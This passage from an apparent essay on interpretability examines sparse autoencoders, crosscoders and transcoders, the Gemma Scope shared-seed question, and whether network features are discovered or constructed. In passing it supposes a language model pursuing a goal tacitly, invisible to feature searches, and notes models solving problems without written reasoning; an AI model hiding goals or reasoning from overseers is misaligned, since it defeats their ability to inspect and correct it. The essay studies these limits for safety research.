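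Their other experiments also show that layers differ more than we might expect from a shared stream. Ordinary SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 70M left 7 to 14 percent of the variance unexplained at their own layer, but 38 to 47 percent at the next layer. The multi-layer SAE also left 7 to 14 percent unexplained at these layers, so a single dictionary can reconstruct them all. But many of its latents can each specialize in one layer, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the layers share features.

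Latents may stay active for only a few layers on a given token partly because the SAE allows just 32 active latents at each layer. A latent may drop out because others have become stronger, even though the network still carries the information it represents. An SAE without a fixed limit would help show how often this happens.

### Latents that span layers by design

A crosscoder goes further and gives each latent one activation for several layers at once. *fmxcoders* (2026) sets out the standard form, which in the notation used earlier for SAEs is:

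f = S(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗ f + cₗ

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, and S is a sparsity step such as TopK. The encoder combines all the layers into one code f, but each layer has its own decoder, so a latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer. These vectors may be long in some layers and close to zero in others. A crosscoder can therefore follow a feature whose direction changes between layers, which a multi-layer SAE cannot do.

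According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), crosscoders remove duplicate latents, which makes it much simpler to trace how a network produces an answer. This helps researchers, but it does not show that the duplicates were one thing in the network.

The crosscoder's design can itself produce latents that span layers. Suppose layer 3 represents "the current word is Eiffel", layer 9 represents "the next word is Tower", and the two always occur together. The network has two variables, and the layers between them compute the second from the first. A TopK crosscoder can represent both with one active latent instead of two, so training favors merging them. The "blue square" problem is the same, but with color and shape instead of layers.

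A different penalty, which sums the lengths of a latent's decoder directions, can remove the incentive. One latent with length 1 in both layers then adds as much to the penalty as two latents that each have length 1 in a single layer. The choice of penalty can therefore affect whether a feature seems to extend over many layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes causal crosscoders, which read only the current layer and earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which may read any layer. In an acausal crosscoder, a latent may help reconstruct layer 3 using information that the network computes only at layer 10. Such a latent may summarize the whole computation well, but it can't be a cause of what happens at layer 3.

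Researchers can still assign a crosscoder latent a location by finding where its decoder direction is longest. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) applies this rule to networks with several parallel residual streams. From layer 4 onward, it assigned most latents to a single stream. But the rule gives every latent a location, even one whose decoder lengths are nearly equal, such as 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. Researchers should report how uneven the lengths are before they treat the location as a fact about the network.

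Latents in a cross-layer transcoder have a clearer starting point. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes each latent as reading the input to the feedforward block at one layer and helping to reconstruct the outputs of that block and all later ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of each latent's decoder length that went to later layers in two public transcoders, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Latents that did not match a neuron generally had shares above 0.8. In late layers, a distinct group that did match neurons had shares of around 0.5.

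A share of 0.8 is unremarkable in an early layer, since a latent that writes equally to its own layer and four later ones reaches it. The contrast with neurons is more informative. The latents with the best independent support also have the most definite location, at least in late layers.

The high shares also need careful interpretation. A feedforward block adds its output to the residual stream once, at its own layer. When a cross-layer latent at layer 5 reconstructs part of layer 9's output, the computation still happens at layer 9. Assigning all of it to one unit at layer 5 may be a harmless shortcut if layer 9 only passes on or amplifies the signal. If layer 9 combines the signal with something else, the assignment is a functional localization fallacy.

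### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders use the same latents for many layers, so finding a latent at two layers does not show that two dictionaries agree. SAEs trained separately on each layer could show such agreement. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) looked for it in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They used one JumpReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B.

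Their method needs no text, only the SAEs' weights:

1. Multiply each latent's decoder direction by its activation threshold, and adjust the encoder to compensate. Activations grow longer in later layers and the thresholds grow with them, so this puts the layers on comparable scales.
2. Pair every latent in one layer with a different latent in the next, so that the total squared difference between their weights is as small as possible.
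3. Give a language model the published descriptions of each pair, and ask whether they mean the same thing, might do so, or differ.

Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the earliest layers, but the number rose after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues concluded that features persist over several layers. They attributed the poor results in early layers mainly to differences in sparsity. For example, the SAE for layer 2 had an average of 141 active latents, while the one for layer 3 had 59. Choosing SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents improved the match.

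They also tried skipping a layer by encoding the activation at one layer, moving each latent's value to its match in the next layer, and decoding the result there. After layer 10, this did little harm to Gemma's predictions. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching did about as well in later layers and better in early ones. The experiment therefore shows that neighboring layers have similar activations, but adds little support for the matches.

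Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. They concluded that the matches between layers probably depend on the shared seed.

A shared seed could matter because all layers write to one residual stream and so share coordinates. Latent 500 would start out pointing the same way in the SAEs for layers 19 and 20. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so training would push both latents in similar directions. They could end up alike even if different seeds would have produced different dictionaries. As in the LessWrong comparison of training texts, some latents could also match because they had barely moved. This makes the case a good candidate for false robustness, since the agreement could come from the shared starting point and not from Gemma.

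The shared seed may not explain all the matches. If latents matched because they had started together, latent 500 in one layer should usually match latent 500 in the next. Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents by number gave a large error, and that reordering them reduced it. The early layers also shared the seed, yet their latents matched badly, so a shared seed is not enough to produce matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any unstable latents at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. If latents there reappear from almost any starting point, a shared one can't account for most of the matches. But they used a different type of SAE, so this evidence is indirect.

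A minority of latents may also have kept their numbers, even though the average error for pairing by number is large. Anyone could check this with the public SAEs by counting how many latents have a partner with the same number, which would happen by chance for only about one in 16,000. A high count would support Paulo and Belrose's explanation, and a count near chance would make it hard to defend.

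Nobody seems to have published a retest with separate seeds. Balagansky and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, which would be useful evidence if the SAEs for its layers had started from different weights. A proper retest would need three comparisons.

| Pair of SAEs | What the agreement would measure |
|---|---|
| Same layer, different seeds | How well any two SAEs can be expected to agree |
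| Neighboring layers, same seed | Agreement under the conditions in Gemma Scope |
| Neighboring layers, different seeds | Agreement without the shared starting point |

If the last figure were close to the second, the seed would explain little. If it were much lower, most of the apparent persistence would come from the training setup.

Different seeds would still not make the layers independent, because the activation after a layer is the activation before it plus what the layer adds. Suppose each layer adds an unrelated vector a third as long as the activation it receives. Projections of the activations onto a typical fixed direction, even one picked at random, would then have a correlation of about 0.95 between neighboring layers and 0.77 across five layers. This correlation alone could make a latent and its match respond to similar text.

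Researchers could reduce the overlap by training SAEs on what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of on the running total. If the same direction appeared in the additions of several layers, copying alone could not explain it, and the evidence that those layers use a common feature would be stronger.

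## Arguments over whether features are discovered or constructed

Two researchers could accept all of these results and still disagree about what SAE features are. One might think that a network contains a definite set of features, which SAEs find imperfectly, while the other might think that no such set exists and that a dictionary is one useful description among many. Better experiments would narrow this disagreement but might not end it, because it is partly about what makes one way of dividing a system into parts correct.

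### Realism and the argument from success

Researchers often use realist language about features. Williams and colleagues quote some who hope to find "the true, disentangled features" of a network or to carve it at its joints. This language can express the modest claim that networks represent some properties of their inputs as directions in activation space, for which there is plenty of evidence. It can also express a very ambitious claim, known as the strong feature hypothesis, that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that a person could understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely, and safety researchers could search the dictionary for anything dangerous.

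Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend realism in detail in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the field's explanations must be "ontic", meaning they refer to real things. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but it isn't an ontic explanation if there is no aether. An explanation based on latents that correspond to nothing in the network would have the same fault.

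To argue that features are real, they adapt the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new cases. This success would be miraculous if the theories were far from true, so they are probably roughly true, and the things they mention probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice:

1. A trained network resembles a theory, because it condenses its training data and predicts new cases. Its success suggests that its internal states correspond to things in the world.
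2. A researcher's explanation of the network is also a theory. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and the states it mentions pass causal tests, it probably describes what the network does.

They conclude that we should be realists about features, and that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure.

The argument makes it hard to believe that a successful network has no internal structure, but it gives much less support to the claim that only one set of features describes that structure correctly. The axis latents and the diagonal latent both reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal measure of faithfulness compares the activations an explanation predicts at each layer with the real ones, so both codes would score perfectly. They also want the explanation to match the network's causal structure. That requirement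 would distinguish the codes, but predicting the activations correctly doesn't show that an explanation meets it.

Their causal tests, which they adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, have a similar gap. Under these tests, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and intervening on the pattern can make the network treat an input without the property as if it had it. The diagonal latent could pass all three tests for the property "both are present" even in a network that reads the two coordinates separately.

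Page, in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, rejects a closely related argument about science in general. Page distinguishes the claim that things exist from the stronger claim that their boundaries exist independently of where we draw them. Mountains and the stripes of a rainbow exist, but nothing in nature marks where one ends and the next begins. Success doesn't require correct boundaries. A driver can reach a town without an accurate map, and a map accurate enough to show every pebble might be too large to use. Successful theories have often been wrong even about what exists, as were those that relied on phlogiston and the optical ether, although they explained a good deal.

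### Computation without a matching feature

The strong feature hypothesis could be false even if many latents correspond to real features. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but the count may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had a variable like this, reading the texts that activate it most would probably not reveal what it does. A researcher who kept only the interpretable latents would discard a real part of the mechanism.

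A network's behavior may also reflect knowledge that none of its states represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this tacit representation. When the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move after searching through many possible continuations, some state has to record the choice, but the reason for it may be spread over the whole search. Similarly, much of animals' behavior promotes the survival of their genes, though few people think animals represent that goal. A language model could also pursue a goal through many small habits, and a search for a "goal" feature would find nothing.

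A list of features also explains only part of how a network works. An "Arabic" feature shows how a network represents the information that a text is in Arabic, but not whether the network recognized the alphabet or the grammar, which would require different mechanisms.

Realists can reply that none of this counts against the features that researchers have already found. Tacit knowledge also depends on parts of the network, even if those parts are not features with a readable meaning. The cases do cast doubt on whether a list of features can be complete, which matters more for some purposes than others. An incomplete list can show that a model has a worrying feature, but only a complete list could show that it has none, and even a complete list wouldn't rule out a tacit goal.

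### Neurons as the real parts

Someone can believe that a network has real parts without believing that SAE features are among them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the network's own neurons are its building blocks and that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Cammarata blames this on flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. On this view, people who train an SAE are studying a second network when they could study the original directly.

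Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of language models, that feedforward neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent, and that most neurons activated in only one kind of context for one kind of reason.

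If these results hold widely, they remove a major reason for preferring learned dictionaries. They don't make neurons any more real as units, because a neuron applies its own nonlinear function however many unrelated roles it has. But a real unit can still be the wrong one for a given explanation. Franklin-Hall calls it a "zooming error" when an explanation uses genuine parts at the wrong scale, such as describing individual atoms to explain how a nerve cell releases transmitters. When several neurons produce a behavior together, their combined activity may explain it better than a list of what each neuron does. Neurons also provide no direct way to divide the residual stream.

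### Usefulness as the standard

Pragmatists think the search for one true list of features is a mistake. Williams and colleagues point out that feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that a single dictionary size is correct. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which are the real parts. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to suit different tasks, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls its approach pragmatic, but it stresses identifiability. If several explanations fit the data equally well, a researcher who reports only one will tend to make false discoveries that do not generalize.

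Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of the pragmatist view. They note that anyone who uses an SAE already assumes that features are sparse and linear. Choosing TopK or JumpReLU adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They also agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and they think the right scale depends on the researcher's goals. This is compatible with realism, because descriptions of the same network at different scales can all be accurate.

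Two leading laboratories have become more pragmatic about interpretability. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year it had turned toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehavior by deployed models and the worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. These are good reasons to change priorities, but they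 are not evidence that networks lack definite components.

It is harder for pragmatists to say whether a useful latent can explain anything if it isn't real. Suppose a network represents "in French" as (1, 0) and "about cooking" as (0, 1). In the SAE's training data, every French text is a recipe and every recipe is in French, so the SAE learns a single diagonal latent for French recipes. One later neuron responds to the first coordinate and makes French words more likely, while another responds to the second and makes food words more likely. On this data, the latent predicts both effects perfectly.

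Then somebody gives the network a recipe in English, so the activation is (0, 1). The diagonal latent can get no closer than (0.5, 0.5), so an explanation based on it predicts a moderate push toward French that the network doesn't produce. The latent was useful because of a regularity in the data, and it stopped being useful when the regularity ended. This matters for safety because, as testingthewaters notes, interpretability research was partly a response to models behaving in new and unexpected ways in unfamiliar situations.

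A pragmatist can respond by requiring more of a useful latent, including correct predictions for unfamiliar inputs and for interventions that nobody considered when training the SAE. The diagonal latent would fail this standard. But a latent that passed would have much of what realists expect of a real part, so the two views would differ mainly over whether more than one decomposition could pass.

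### Subspaces, real patterns and perspectives

Some intermediate views hold that the network has definite units but that individual latents are not those units. The unit may instead be a subspace or a family of related latents. The best support for this is that a subspace or family can stay the same while individual directions change. In GPT-2, for example, the unstable latents varied from run to run but kept spanning similar regions. A subspace also doesn't depend on which directions we use to describe it.

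The main difficulty is that broad claims are easier to confirm. The most reproducible subspace is the full 768-dimensional space, which every large dictionary is likely to span, but researchers learn nothing about how GPT-2 works by finding it again. When they find that a subspace recurs, they therefore need to show that it is smaller or more specific than they would expect from chance and the overall shape of the activations.

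Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a different compromise. A pattern counts as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element. One of the paper's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Recording every cell of a 64 by 64 grid takes 4,096 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, its position takes 12 bits and its shape and direction take 4 more, and these 16 bits are also enough to predict the grid's later states. The glider is therefore a real pattern, although the rules refer only to cells. Dennett adds that two people can find different patterns in the same noisy data, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which pattern is the true one.

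By this standard, many latents are real patterns in a network's activations. But meeting the standard doesn't show that a latent is part of the network's mechanism, because the giraffe latent also shortens the description, as do latents from random networks whose activations retain structure from the text. The fifty attributes explain the drawing network better because they also predict the unicorn. Dennett's view becomes much more useful for finding mechanisms if we also require patterns to hold under interventions like this one.

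Wimsatt's own pluralism, in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, is about whole ways of dividing a system. He argues that as systems become more complex, they stop having neat levels and need several overlapping perspectives, such as the anatomy, physiology and genetics of an organism. Each perspective works well for some questions, but none covers the whole system. In the most tangled systems, which he calls causal thickets, it may be unclear which perspective a problem belongs to. Neurons, pieces of weight matrices and SAE latents could provide three such perspectives on a language model.

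It is reasonable to hope that different decompositions of a network can all be valid perspectives on it, but perspectives have to be consistent where they overlap. An anatomist and a physiologist describe kidneys differently, yet they should agree about what happens to an animal that loses both of them. Two decompositions should likewise give the same prediction for any edit that both can describe. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong about that edit.

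### Where to draw the boundaries

All these views need a way to separate good divisions from bad ones. Realists need it to say which list is true, and pluralists need it to avoid accepting every list. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have not provided one. Quarter-neurons pass Craver's tests, and tightening the tests can exclude too much. Quarter-neurons qualify if parts need only some stable properties, but if parts need the most stable properties possible, only the basic particles of physics qualify, and the channels and membranes of the textbook explanation do not. This stricter requirement would also exclude SAE features, because the most stable description of a language model is its arithmetic, which holds for every input.

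Another option is to define good parts as the ones scientists accept. Franklin-Hall replies that this describes what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it. The answer would be especially weak for SAEs, since the field hasn't settled on its units. Franklin-Hall also observes that a system has components only relative to some behavior, and that people choose the behavior. The realist can accept this, because once we have chosen a behavior, such as naming the first letter of a word, the network may still determine which division explains it best.

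Page illustrates the underlying problem with a key. We can't see inside a keyhole to compare its shape with the key's, but we know that the two match when the lock opens. Page argues that no comparable test is possible for a way of dividing nature into objects. Observation can't provide one, because finer divisions fit it equally well. If the earth passes between the sun and the moon, then the two halves of the earth pass between the halves of the sun and the halves of the moon. Every observation that supports three objects also supports six.

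Simplicity doesn't solve the problem either, because a strange scheme can have fewer terms than ours. Page borrows one from the philosopher Eli Hirsch that has two terms where ours has three. A "moonsun" is anything that is either the moon or the sun, and an "earthsun" is anything that is either the earth or the sun. The sun is whatever is both. Page doubts, however, that overlapping items like these should count as individual objects.

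A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could represent the moon, the earth and the sun with two latents, a moonsun latent (1, 0) and an earthsun latent (0, 1). The moon activates the first, the earth activates the second and the sun activates both. If the three objects are equally common, 1.33 latents are active on average. A dictionary with a separate latent for each object has three latents, but only one is active at a time. Which dictionary is simpler depends on whether we count all latents or only the active ones. An SAE's designer decides how to balance the two counts by setting the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty. A realist could reply that training may make networks economical too, in which case sparsity would be evidence about the networks themselves, but someone would have to show this for the network in question.

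Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasize that researchers know every weight in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, which is an advantage over studying the rest of nature. In the small example where one later neuron reads the diagonal, that neuron's weights are good evidence that the network uses that direction. In a real language model, thousands of neurons read the residual stream in different directions, so the weights yield far too many candidates. Researchers would still need a reason to group some of them and ignore others.

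Page's standard is also stricter than researchers need. Page asks for boundaries that do not depend on human interests, whereas the practical worry about SAEs is that the SAE itself imposes the boundaries. A boundary could depend on which behavior we want to explain without being an artifact of the sparsity penalty.

### When two detections are of the same thing

Robustness looks like a promising way to choose between divisions, and it excludes many arbitrary ones. Suppose an SAE replaced its "dog" latent with two copies that point in the same direction, one active at even-numbered positions in the text and the other at odd-numbered ones. The reconstruction, the number of active latents and the effect of any ablation would all stay the same. The two copies are the neural counterpart of Page's half-planets. But there are countless ways to split a latent like this, and little in training would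 favor one over another, so the same halves would probably not reappear in a separate run.

A bad division can still reappear if something favors it every time, as probably happened with the latents for name order in the Mary and John task. Robustness is therefore much better at ruling out arbitrary divisions than systematic ones.

Appeals to agreement between methods also face a more basic problem, which is that someone has to decide when the methods have detected the same thing. Hacking gives a case in which this is easy. Electron microscopes show small dense bodies in blood platelets, and fluorescence microscopes, which work on different physical principles, show dots in the same arrangement. Biologists mount the sample on a tiny grid with labeled squares, so they can tell by location that they are looking at the same bodies, regardless of what the bodies look like. SAE features have no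 comparable location, so researchers have to identify them by their properties.

| Reason to treat two latents as one feature | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Their decoder directions are similar | A latent that blends two features can match either one |
| They are active on the same inputs | Different variables may always occur together in the data |
| Removing them has similar effects | Different variables may affect the same later component |
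| Their descriptions are similar | The descriptions may be too vague to distinguish them |

The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 cannot define when two directions are the same feature. The direction (1, 0) matches the diagonal (1, 1), which matches (0, 1), so these two perpendicular axes would have to be the same feature. A stricter threshold has the same problem, since even at 0.9, two successive matches can link directions with a similarity of only 0.62.

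In practice, the problem is often less serious than this suggests. A typical stable latent in Lim and colleagues' study had one clear match in another SAE and no other close match, so any reasonable threshold would give the same pairing. The judgment that the two latents correspond is firmer if they also have similar directions and effects. When several candidates match about equally well, as may happen with latents for neighboring hues on a circle, no threshold will settle which match is right, and the individual latent may have been the wrong thing to count.

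Robustness depends on judging that latents are the same, and researchers can test that judgment by comparing the latents in several ways. But these tests don't supply the account of good parts that Franklin-Hall says is missing. Two methods could find what is clearly the same direction even if the network uses it only as a mixture of two others.
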